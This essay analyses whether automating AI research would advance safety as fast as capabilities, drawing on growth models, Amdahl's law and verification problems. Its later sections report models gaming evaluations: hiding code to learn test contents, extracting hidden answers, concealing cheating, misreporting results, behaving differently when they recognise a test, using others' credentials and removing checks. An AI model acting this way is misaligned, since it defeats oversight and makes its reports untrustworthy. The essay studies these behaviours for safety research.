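Extra copies of an AI researcher speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results. As Epoch AI points out, two copies of a paper describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one. Standard growth models assume that researchers can divide work this way without limit. The assumption is doubtful for both capabilities and safety research, and its failure would weaken the symmetry objection only if safety research is harder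 to divide.

The discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* considers whether many people could separately attempt the whole chain of steps in the hope that one succeeds. One participant proposes a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that perhaps 1% will succeed.

More teams cannot shorten a chain in which every step is necessary. But theory is often slow because researchers try approaches that fail, and separate teams can try different approaches at once. If there are ten possible approaches and each takes a year to test, a lone researcher needs five and a half years on average to find the right one, while ten researchers need one year. Some of the work that looks serial is therefore a search that teams can split up, although it still ends only when someone recognizes the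 right answer.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for the effect of steps that do not speed up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up of a task when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Here s is the share of the original time that stays fixed, and n is the factor by which the rest speeds up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety project and a capabilities project both take 100 days. AI cannot shorten 20 days of the safety project, perhaps because people have to discuss and approve each stage, but it cannot shorten only five days of the capabilities project. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the safety project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days and the capabilities project takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 days. Safety work is then 3.6 times as fast as before, and capabilities work is 6.9 times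 as fast.

| Speed-up of all other steps | Safety (20% fixed) | Capabilities (5% fixed) | Safety relative to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 16.8 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

This is an exception to the symmetry objection, because safety falls further behind as AI becomes more capable, even if allocation and verification stay the same.

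However able the researchers become, safety can fall behind by at most a factor of four, which is the ratio between the two fixed shares. In the growth model with unequal exponents, by contrast, the ratio of safety output to capabilities output kept falling forever. A company that started with 10% of its research labor on safety could make up for a fourfold loss by raising that share to about 31%, as long as the additional projects could run side by side.

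Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes. An automated researcher can start a second project while it waits for results from the first, so waiting does not necessarily reduce its output. Output does fall when the next step depends on the result, as in Soares's chains, or when the slow step uses up something scarce, such as a human reviewer's time.

The fixed shares may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, their share shrinks as technology improves but never reaches zero. If progress halved both shares in the example, the limits would double to 10 and 40, and safety could still end up a factor of four behind. For safety to catch up, its share would have to shrink faster than the share in capabilities research.

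Amdahl's law assumes that a project consists of the same steps before and after the speed-up. But once some steps become faster, a team can do more of those and fewer of the slow ones. For example, it could run thousands of automated tests before asking a person to review a single result. The law then underestimates the gain. How much time this saves safety researchers depends on whether the faster steps can replace human judgment.

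*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers limit alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes the belief that a lack of AI capability is holding alignment research back, and that the research will therefore speed up along with the risks. Some forecasters have concluded from this belief that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to 12 months.

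If that is right and a company postpones its safety work until AI can do it, its institutions may not be ready to use the help. But capabilities research needs institutions too, so these barriers count against the symmetry objection only if they slow safety research more than capabilities research.

### Waiting for computing power

Capabilities research also has a slow step. Researchers often have to run expensive experiments to find better algorithms, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If safety research depends less on such experiments, a gain in research ability should help it more than it helps capabilities research.

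The researchers Forethought interviewed expected experiments to limit progress even with 900 times the cognitive labor. They knew the work firsthand, but there were only five of them, and they were judging a situation nobody had experienced.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is close to zero, more of one is of little use without more of the other.

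Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite answers about whether automated researchers could keep accelerating progress without many more chips. In the baseline model they could, because computing power and labor are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for the increasing computing power that frontier experiments need. In that model the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so additional thinking may achieve little unless computing power grows in proportion. Whitfill and Wu describe their work as the first empirical estimate for frontier AI research and warn that data on research computing and wages are limited.

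*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. It cites estimates of the returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, where anything above 1 favors acceleration. But the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, and nobody has established whether experiments do need this.

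What the computing power is used for also matters to the symmetry objection. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing power researchers use for experiments from the inference compute that runs the automated researchers. A shortage of inference compute affects both fields, because automated researchers need chips to work on safety just as they do to work on capabilities. If computing power for experiments is short, it holds back whichever field's experiments need more of it.

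If that field is capabilities research, the result of the earlier example can reverse, with safety research speeding up more. Suppose that half the time in a capabilities project goes to training runs that a better researcher cannot shorten, while the fixed share in safety stays at 20%. Speeding up everything else a hundredfold then makes capabilities research about twice as fast and safety research 4.8 times as fast. The formula is the same as before, and only the guess about the fixed share in capabilities research has changed.

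In 2013 Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence on hardware, because he expected economic growth to supply more computing power, which would help the builders of unfriendly AI most. But automation can raise research ability much faster than factories can deliver chips, and dependence on hardware then slows capabilities research. When hardware becomes abundant, Yudkowsky's conclusion applies again.

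It is less clear how much the shortage of computing power limits safety research, because the estimates above concern AI research in general or work on capabilities. A proof or a conceptual argument needs almost no experiments. A team studying why a small model obeys instructions hidden in an email can manage with a few chips. But a team testing whether a training method keeps the most capable models honest has to train and test such models, which can require as much computing power as capabilities experiments. Because areas of safety research differ so much, some forecasters score each one separately for its dependence on computing power.

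The safety research that needs the least computing power is mostly theory, which Soares considers the most serial kind. Even if a shortage of chips doesn't limit this work, it can still be slow unless automated researchers think much faster than people and the work requires only thought. Experimental safety research is easier to divide among many copies, but it competes with capabilities research for the same chips. If chips limit both, and a company assigns safety half its automated researchers but a tenth of its experimental computing power, safety's share of the results will be closer to a tenth than to a half.

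## Whether safety results can be checked as well as capability results

Automated researchers will produce far more text than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, roughly ten thousand times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. In capabilities research, people can often check a single score instead of reading all that text. If safety research has fewer such scores, a smaller share of its output is usable. The symmetry objection allows for such a gap.

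Developers also need good checks before the research starts, because they train an AI system by adjusting it until some signal indicates that its work is right. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, they will struggle to build a good automated alignment researcher. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), describes several ways training can go wrong even if the AI isn't scheming. The AI may cheat, for example by bypassing the tests for its code (reward hacking). It may tell its evaluators what they want to hear (sycophancy). Or the evaluators may be unable to judge its work.

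### Three classes of research

Carlsmith sorts research into three classes by how people judge it. He calls the easiest class to judge "number go up", because the main question is whether some measurement improved. Capabilities research has plenty of this work, such as reducing a language model's errors in predicting internet text. Safety research has some as well, such as lowering the rate at which a model cheats or flatters, or raising its score on a test of honesty.

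The next class is ordinary empirical science, which Carlsmith calls "normal science". Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. These questions are vaguer than whether a number went up, but scientists have a good record of settling them. Carlsmith attributes that record to experiments and mathematics, and thinks fields do worse where either is missing. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments.

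Parts of capabilities research belong in this class, because researchers have to interpret results and decide which experiment to run next. So does a lot of alignment research. Carlsmith's examples include the finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that language models became notably misaligned after training on insecure computer code. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid it. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, since they can inspect and change any part of a model and repeat an experiment at computer speed.

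The hardest class to check is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. Work belongs in this class if there is no better way to check it, regardless of how much original thought it took. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong here because physicists could test its predictions.

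Much alignment research is conceptual, such as defining what an agent is or arguing that a future system will be safe to deploy. Carlsmith lists no capabilities work as conceptual, but elsewhere in the essay he imagines a company asking its AI for an overall plan to build AGI. The AI plays to the company's mistaken ideas, and the plan fails. Before trying the plan, the company could judge it only by thinking about it.

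| Class | How people judge it | Capabilities example | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by a number | Whether the number improved | Reducing errors in predicting text | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Ordinary empirical science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Explaining why a method works on small models but fails on large ones | Finding out whether auditors can detect a model's hidden objective |
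| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | A plan for building AGI | An argument that a future system will be safe |

Work can also move from one class to another. When researchers first discussed AI systems that deceive their developers, they had no models capable enough to experiment on, but now they have them. A mathematical result can belong to two classes at once, because researchers can check the proof but have to argue about whether its definitions capture what people mean by words like "agent".

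Safety and capabilities research both include scored, empirical and conceptual work, so a gap in how much of their work survives checking can come simply from a different mix of the three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both fields 90% of scored work, 70% of empirical work and 20% of conceptual work survives. If capabilities research is 60% scored, 35% empirical and 5% conceptual, about 80% of it survives overall. If safety research is 20% scored, 40% empirical and 40% conceptual, 54% does.

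Dropping the conceptual work would raise safety's yield to 77%, almost level with capabilities, but that would help only if safety can do without such work. According to Carlsmith, some people in the field think conceptual research is the only kind that matters, and others think it is irrelevant. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build, mainly through empirical work, an automated alignment researcher as good as the best human experts.

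The field's own history suggests that conceptual work is hard to judge. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do good, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Both are human, and Yudkowsky thinks both are honest. He expects arguments about alignment to be much harder to judge when they come from an AI that may be lying.

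One commenter on the essay called the three classes a distraction from what matters, which is how easy progress is to verify. The commenter added that biologists with poor judgment eventually lose an argument because their opponents can keep gathering evidence, whereas bad ideas in philosophy can persist indefinitely. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to identify what makes verification easy or hard.

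### A test too dangerous to run

The classes describe how people check research now. Griffin raises a different difficulty in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, the note for the UK AI Security Institute. More direct tests are often less safe. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not hold for people.

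Griffin argues that a company doing capabilities research can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. If it wants an AI that makes money, it can put the AI to work and count the profit. It may lose money or end up in court, but it can learn from that and try again. Even tasks with no obvious score, such as writing a good document on company culture, may eventually affect profit. Similarly, a research idea that is hard to judge by itself eventually affects benchmark results. Griffin claims only that the feedback is fairly safe, not that improving capabilities this way is safe, since the company may end up with a misaligned system.

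Alignment research may have no comparable test, since the most direct one would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and learn from the catastrophe. Safer substitutes have their own problems. For example, an AI trained to produce alignment research that human experts approve of may produce research that is convincing but wrong.

One crux for Griffin is whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. If they can't, and this difference from capabilities research persists as AI systems improve themselves, automated alignment could fail even though the problem has a solution. Griffin is less worried that feedback on alignment research might be rare, because that problem seems to affect both fields more equally.

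Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a similar argument in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. People can ultimately measure capabilities by AI revenue, and later perhaps by the world's production of chips and electricity, but for alignment they have only human judgment, which may be faulty. He added that capabilities researchers can always recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not be able to.

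Dai concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on automating alignment research could remove its disadvantage. He saw laws or social norms against racing ahead as the only apparent societal remedy. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed, though he granted only that such a disadvantage was very possible. This is still a considerable concession, because he had written the essay to argue for automating alignment research.

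*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating research, argues that the only unusually hard thing to verify in AI safety is the end goal, whether people can safely build superintelligence. It is no harder than in other fields to check whether a paper is technically correct, whether other researchers build on it, or whether a tool works under its stated assumptions. The essay's example is AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are scheming. The paper that introduced AI control clearly had an impact, because it started a new subfield, but nobody knows yet whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

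Other fields can't use their end goals to train an AI either. A company that wants an automated biologist can't train it on whether its work cures Alzheimer's, because each answer would take years. It has to use quicker but less reliable signals, just as a company training an automated safety researcher would. The author also points out that universities train human researchers without waiting for feedback on hundreds of their papers.

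This answers the part of Griffin's argument about training, but not the other part. A drug company eventually learns whether its drug works from a trial in which a failure harms a limited number of people. A company that builds a superintelligence relying on automated alignment research has no equivalent trial beforehand. The author accepts this and is still fairly worried.

### Faults in capability scores

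Lermen lists three things that make capabilities efficient to train: rewards that a computer can verify, known right answers and "the inability of a model to fake high performance". The third has become doubtful. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

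METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

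| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. So when one capability test fails badly, evaluators may still be able to rely on others.

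Scores can also be wrong when the model does nothing improper. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a widely used test in which models change real software projects. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

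OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tasks have tests that reject correct solutions or enforce requirements the instructions never mention. Others have tests that accept incomplete solutions, or instructions that mislead the model. A pass rate of 80.3% means that the best models also passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from a project's history.

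Lermen's own example of a clean score is SWE-bench Verified, an earlier version of the test, on which the best models rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% in early 2026. But OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified before his preprint appeared in June 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, called the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its material in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after the July audit.

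*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that the important question in capabilities research is "which line went up". A researcher can choose a benchmark that makes a method look better than it is, or tune the method so closely to one data set that it fails everywhere else. A programmer who commented on the essay reported that almost every self-optimizing system they had built eventually broke or cheated its score. These systems often looked finished on the first day but then needed about a month of corrections.

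These cases weaken the claim that capabilities research has clean measurements, but the field keeps the advantage Dai described, which is that researchers can make a mistake and then discover it. Someone eventually uses the software that a coding model writes, and if it doesn't work, the model's high score was misleading. OpenAI found the faults in both tests by examining them, and it lost some time and a recommendation.

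### Commercial reasons to fix the checks

Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that cheating and flattery by AI damage all kinds of work, including capabilities research. A company whose AI cheats on coding tasks will make slower progress on capabilities, so it has a strong reason to stop the cheating. Companies also want AI that can design products or look for cancer treatments. To get it, they will have to solve evaluation problems similar to those in alignment research, and their solutions may work there too.

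*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* applies the same reasoning to conceptual work. Neuroscientists often complain that they have more data than theory, and choosing a good question is a large part of research in any field. Companies that want more than better coding assistants therefore have a reason to train AI in research judgment. If models remain poor at such judgment, the author expects automation to speed up capabilities research somewhat more than safety research.

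Some evidence suggests that companies can reduce cheating by their models when they try. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Two other models did so far more often: Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, 62.8% of the time, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, 50.9%. All four companies have a commercial reason to stop their models from cheating, so having that reason evidently isn't enough to ensure that a company succeeds quickly.

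Carlsmith himself sees limits to this reassurance. A company can restart a training run that cheating has ruined, but it may not get a second attempt if cheating ruins the argument that a powerful AI is safe. Methods for judging vaguer work may also come too late. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion may automate capabilities research first and leave biology, and those methods with it, for later. Or it may train AI systems only on tasks with clear scores until they are capable enough to handle everything else, by which time they might be much more dangerous.

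Commercial pressure also works only on faults that cost money. Customers complain about broken software, but a wrong theory of how a superintelligence will behave costs nothing until someone builds one. The companies' incentives therefore apply to the everyday checks on safety research but not to Griffin's test.

### Using empirical work to improve conceptual work

Carlsmith's other reply does address the missing test. He expects automated researchers to be useful first for empirical alignment research, where people can check the results. Companies could then use these researchers to study how to check research, including conceptual work.

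One approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. An AI can break a long argument into pieces, or two AIs can debate it in front of a human judge. Automated researchers could run many experiments to find out which of these techniques work. Carlsmith has suggested planting errors in philosophical arguments and counting how many a technique catches. He has also proposed having AI systems forecast the future of simulated civilizations, then running the simulations to check the forecasts.

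Experiments like these would give conceptual work something like a score, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Another commenter on his essay says from experience that readers can usually confirm a flaw that an AI points out in a paper, but can't confirm that a paper has no flaws when the AI reports none. Carlsmith also doubts that oversight techniques can extend human judgment indefinitely. He doesn't expect that a large team of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it.

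People can also judge work by where it came from. Someone who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still find out who wrote it and whether other physicists trust the author. For an AI, Carlsmith would study how its behavior on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't, and look inside the model for signs of deception. He thinks huge amounts of automated research could make these methods much stronger, as long as the AI systems don't deliberately mislead the people who study them.

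Carlsmith also responds to the worry that nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence. He argues that engineers learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mostly through work they could check with experiments or mathematics, and that people constantly use evidence from situations they have seen to predict ones they have not. For example, you can be confident that a friend won't murder you next Tuesday. He also thinks a superintelligence would be easier to contain if people only examined its internals.

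Rocket engineers could learn from blowing up a few rockets on the way to a working one, and Griffin thinks alignment research lacks this kind of feedback. But Carlsmith's plan begins with an automated researcher about as good as the best human experts. Other experts could judge its work roughly as they judge a colleague's, and its mistakes would probably be less disastrous than a superintelligence's. Researchers could then test their methods on this weaker system and correct them before anyone builds a stronger one.

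That is the fairly safe and fairly direct feedback Griffin is looking for. It is reliable only if results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones at every step. The last step, from a system that people could stop to one they could not, remains untested until someone takes it. Carlsmith's reply therefore narrows the gap between the available tests and the real one but doesn't close it, and nobody has measured how large a gap is acceptable.

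### Models that recognize safety tests

AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike a rocket on a test stand, some models behave differently as a result.

In November 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model scored high on evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of its behavior. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5). To produce these figures, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

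cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, either in which direction or by how much. A model might notice a test and behave better, or notice it and behave worse, and 43% could mean either.

A model's written reasoning can badly understate how often it recognizes a test. Lermen reports that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, mentioned being in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while readings of its internal states showed awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behavior increased modestly, which is evidence that the model behaved somewhat better because it recognized the test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognize tests.

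In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

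peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and tested only one task this way. On a broader set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first looked almost unbelievably honest. A closer look at attempts the grader had marked as cheating, which peralice had taken for grading errors, showed that the model had misreported the numbers its own code used. If the result holds up more widely, the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for the same model may understate how often it cheats when nothing suggests a test.

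OpenAI has evidence that models can also behave worse in a safety test than in real use. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respect warnings" with how they behaved in similar real situations, taken from anonymized logs of the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

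Success depended on the model's guess about the purpose of the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions and that they should therefore ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

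These results suggest that the size and direction of the bias depend on the model and on what it infers the test is about. If so, researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount, as they could if models always behaved 10% better in tests. Comparing tests with real use is a better remedy, and for today's models it gives fairly direct and safe feedback. But that feedback comes only after a company has deployed the model, which is too late for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

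When a model recognizes a test, its capability scores are distorted less than its safety scores. A model that knows it is taking a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, unless it cheats or deliberately does badly. In a safety test the right behavior is often easy to produce, so a good score may show only that the model knew what the testers wanted. METR makes this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behavior, but wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

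The problem also seems to grow as models become more capable. OpenAI says each generation of models is better at recognizing tests, and that a test environment one generation takes for real may look artificial to the next. More capable AI helps the testers too. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehavior, and Infobae reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records.

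If recognition improves faster than detection, the share of safety results that are usable falls as ability rises. Suppose each tenfold gain in ability halves the share of safety results that survive checking but doesn't change the share for capabilities. A hundredfold gain would then cut the ratio of usable safety results to usable capability results to a quarter of its original value. In the growth model, this is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.7 for safety and 1 for capabilities. The symmetry objection would be correct that the gap comes from verification, but the gap would compound as ability rose, even if the division of labor stayed fixed and raw output sped up equally in both fields.

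## Whether both kinds of research need the same abilities and the same trust

Developers also train models on scores, so a shortage of good scores for safety research can leave a model worse at safety research than at capabilities research, as well as leaving safety results in doubt. The symmetry objection assumes that a gain in ability raises output in both fields by the same factor. That is true only if both fields need the same abilities and people can rely on the model equally in both.

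### What companies train models to do

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, examines what it would take to leave safety research and strategic decisions almost entirely to AI systems. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that a company may find it easier to train intensively on tasks that are easy to check and hope the skills carry over to everything else. If the skills carry over poorly, the systems will specialize in AI research and a few commercial niches, and they might become useful for the most important safety work only once they are extremely capable.

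According to the paper, there is no short-term commercial reward for good judgment in areas with little feedback, or for alignment research that makes scheming less likely but doesn't improve the product.

Carlsmith adds two mundane causes. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train on and few experts to grade new work. AI systems are also generally much better at a task when someone has worked to make them good at it, for instance by building the right tools and interfaces. A company that does this for coding but not for safety research will improve its AI's coding more than its safety research.

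In the growth model, a verification problem lowers only the usable yield of safety research. If the problem also affects training, the model does worse safety research, and premise 2 of the symmetry objection is false. Defenders can still call verification the root cause, but they then need better checks during training, because more reviewers can catch more errors in finished work without teaching the model a skill it lacks. Once a company has trained a model on its best test, though, a high score on that test is weaker evidence that the model has the skill.

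### A delay or a widening gap

The effect could repeat with every generation of models. A model that is good at writing scored coding tasks but poor at judging arguments about alignment will help train its successor, so the successor will also get better training for capabilities research than for safety research. This is an inference from how companies train models, not a measured effect.

It matters whether safety ability arrives late or grows more slowly. Suppose a model starts with an ability of 1 in both fields, and each training cycle triples its ability at capabilities research (the numbers are invented). The table compares safety ability that stays one cycle behind with safety ability that only doubles each cycle.

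| Cycles completed | Capabilities ability | Safety ability, one cycle behind | Ratio to capabilities | Safety ability, doubling | Ratio to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 0.33 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 243 | 81 | 0.33 | 32 | 0.13 |

A delay cuts the ratio of safety output to capabilities output by two-thirds once, and the ratio then stays the same. With slower growth, the ratio falls every cycle, as it would in the growth model with an exponent of about 0.63 for safety and 1 for capabilities. Over the first two cycles, slower growth lowers the ratio less than a delay does, so comparing only one or two generations of models could be misleading.

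Some evidence suggests that skills carry over from one area to another. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. Telling models to "think step by step" helped with many kinds of problems and contributed to the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Greenblatt and Stastny think it very likely that training in one area will substantially help in others by the time AI systems are capable enough to take over safety work.

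In April 2025, Carlsmith judged the best models to be decent at philosophy, and better at it than most smart undergraduates, even though philosophy has few answers anyone can check. He also thinks conceptual research could in one way be easier to automate than empirical research, since feedback on it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

A model can produce poor results even when it has the ability to do better. If a different prompt or a little extra training brings out good work, Carlsmith would generally say that the model was already capable of it. Getting good safety work from such a model might take little effort, provided someone can recognize that work when the model produces it.

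### Shared weaknesses and unequal trust

Capabilities research also requires judgment. Current AI systems have poor judgment, handle messy conceptual problems badly and are unreliable where there is no known right answer. These weaknesses hold back both fields, so progress on them should speed up both, which supports the symmetry objection.

Philosophical skill may be an exception, since it seems more useful for alignment than for making AI more capable. But a model probably could not become good at philosophy without becoming better at messy conceptual thinking in general.

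Before people hand conceptual alignment research to an AI, they need to know both that it is good at the research and that it will do the work as intended. More capable models may acquire the skill without special effort, but they can still flatter their users or act against their developers' instructions. If trust is harder to achieve than skill, more capable models will help capabilities research before people can trust them with much of safety research.

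A company can ask an AI that tends to flatter people to design a faster training method, because the company can test whether the method saves computing time. But if the same AI argues that the company's next model is safe, the company may believe the argument only because it is what the company wants to hear.

Capabilities research also needs some trust in the AI, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix some alignment problems. But Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a company might make the fastest progress by tolerating other alignment problems, and that these could do more harm in work that is harder to check.

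Alignment research may also require an AI to think about more dangerous subjects, such as human psychology, game theory and computer security. Yudkowsky has raised this worry, and Carlsmith agrees that, other things being equal, it favors automating narrower sciences. He still considers the added risk worth taking, because the internet text that models train on already covers these subjects.

Greenblatt and Stastny expect automation to favor safety in one respect. They think work on making AI systems safe to rely on benefits more from extra thinking, relative to computing power, than capabilities research does. As automation makes thinking more abundant relative to chips, this work should become easier compared with capabilities research.

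Greenblatt and Stastny describe the burden of this work as a tax, which is the research effort needed to keep AI systems safe to rely on at some level of capability, relative to the effort needed to reach that level. The tax could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as systems improve, or it could be 1,000%, meaning ten times as much effort on safety as on capabilities. They expect it to become small eventually, though the total over the whole period might be substantial.

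The tax helps show when a constant ratio of safety to capabilities research is enough. A company with 20 automated researchers on safety and 80 on capabilities has enough safety researchers for a tax of up to 25%. If the tax rises above that, the company has to move researchers to safety, slow down or accept more risk, even if AI speeds up both fields equally.

### Proposals to advance the abilities safety work needs

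Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to become able to do all safety work earlier relative to when they reach more dangerous levels of capability. The skills they have in mind include researching messy conceptual questions, anticipating safety problems and making strategic decisions with little feedback. People could then hand safety work to weaker systems, which Greenblatt and Stastny consider less likely to scheme, and those systems would have more time to do it before other dangers arrived.

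They suggest training models on tasks that demand similar judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting. Companies could also recruit human experts to provide examples and feedback, or run experiments to find out which kinds of training carry over to the skills they want. The authors prefer to target narrow skills, because making AI systems more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress.

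Governments could pay for such work. Forethought proposes grants and prizes for companies that develop helpful AI capabilities, and advance commitments to buy access to AI that has them.

If the symmetry objection is right about ability, these proposals will achieve little, because greater ability would not make AI safer at any given level of capability. Training for safety-relevant skills improves the ratio of safety to capability only if those skills help safety research more than capabilities research. That would require premise 2 to be at least partly false.

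One critic of such proposals doubts that anyone can improve narrow abilities selectively. Even if a technique improved only philosophical reasoning, another developer might use a similar technique to improve research skills. Faster AI progress would also leave less time for work that AI may not shorten much, such as winning support for a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use their chips. The critic would rather see more direct work on alignment, but would reconsider if someone showed that a narrow ability can improve through a mechanism that doesn't work for other abilities. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

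In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai proposes making AI systems better strategists. Good enough strategists might realize that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous to pursue while they are still poor at alignment and philosophy. They could then help people bring about a pause.

Dai previously focused on improving AI systems' philosophical ability, so that aligned systems could help align the next generation, but he thinks this may be too hard. Strategy has some of the same problems, since reality provides little feedback and people have to judge the results. He considers its goal clearer, though, and strategy at the highest level builds on simpler kinds that are easier to train.

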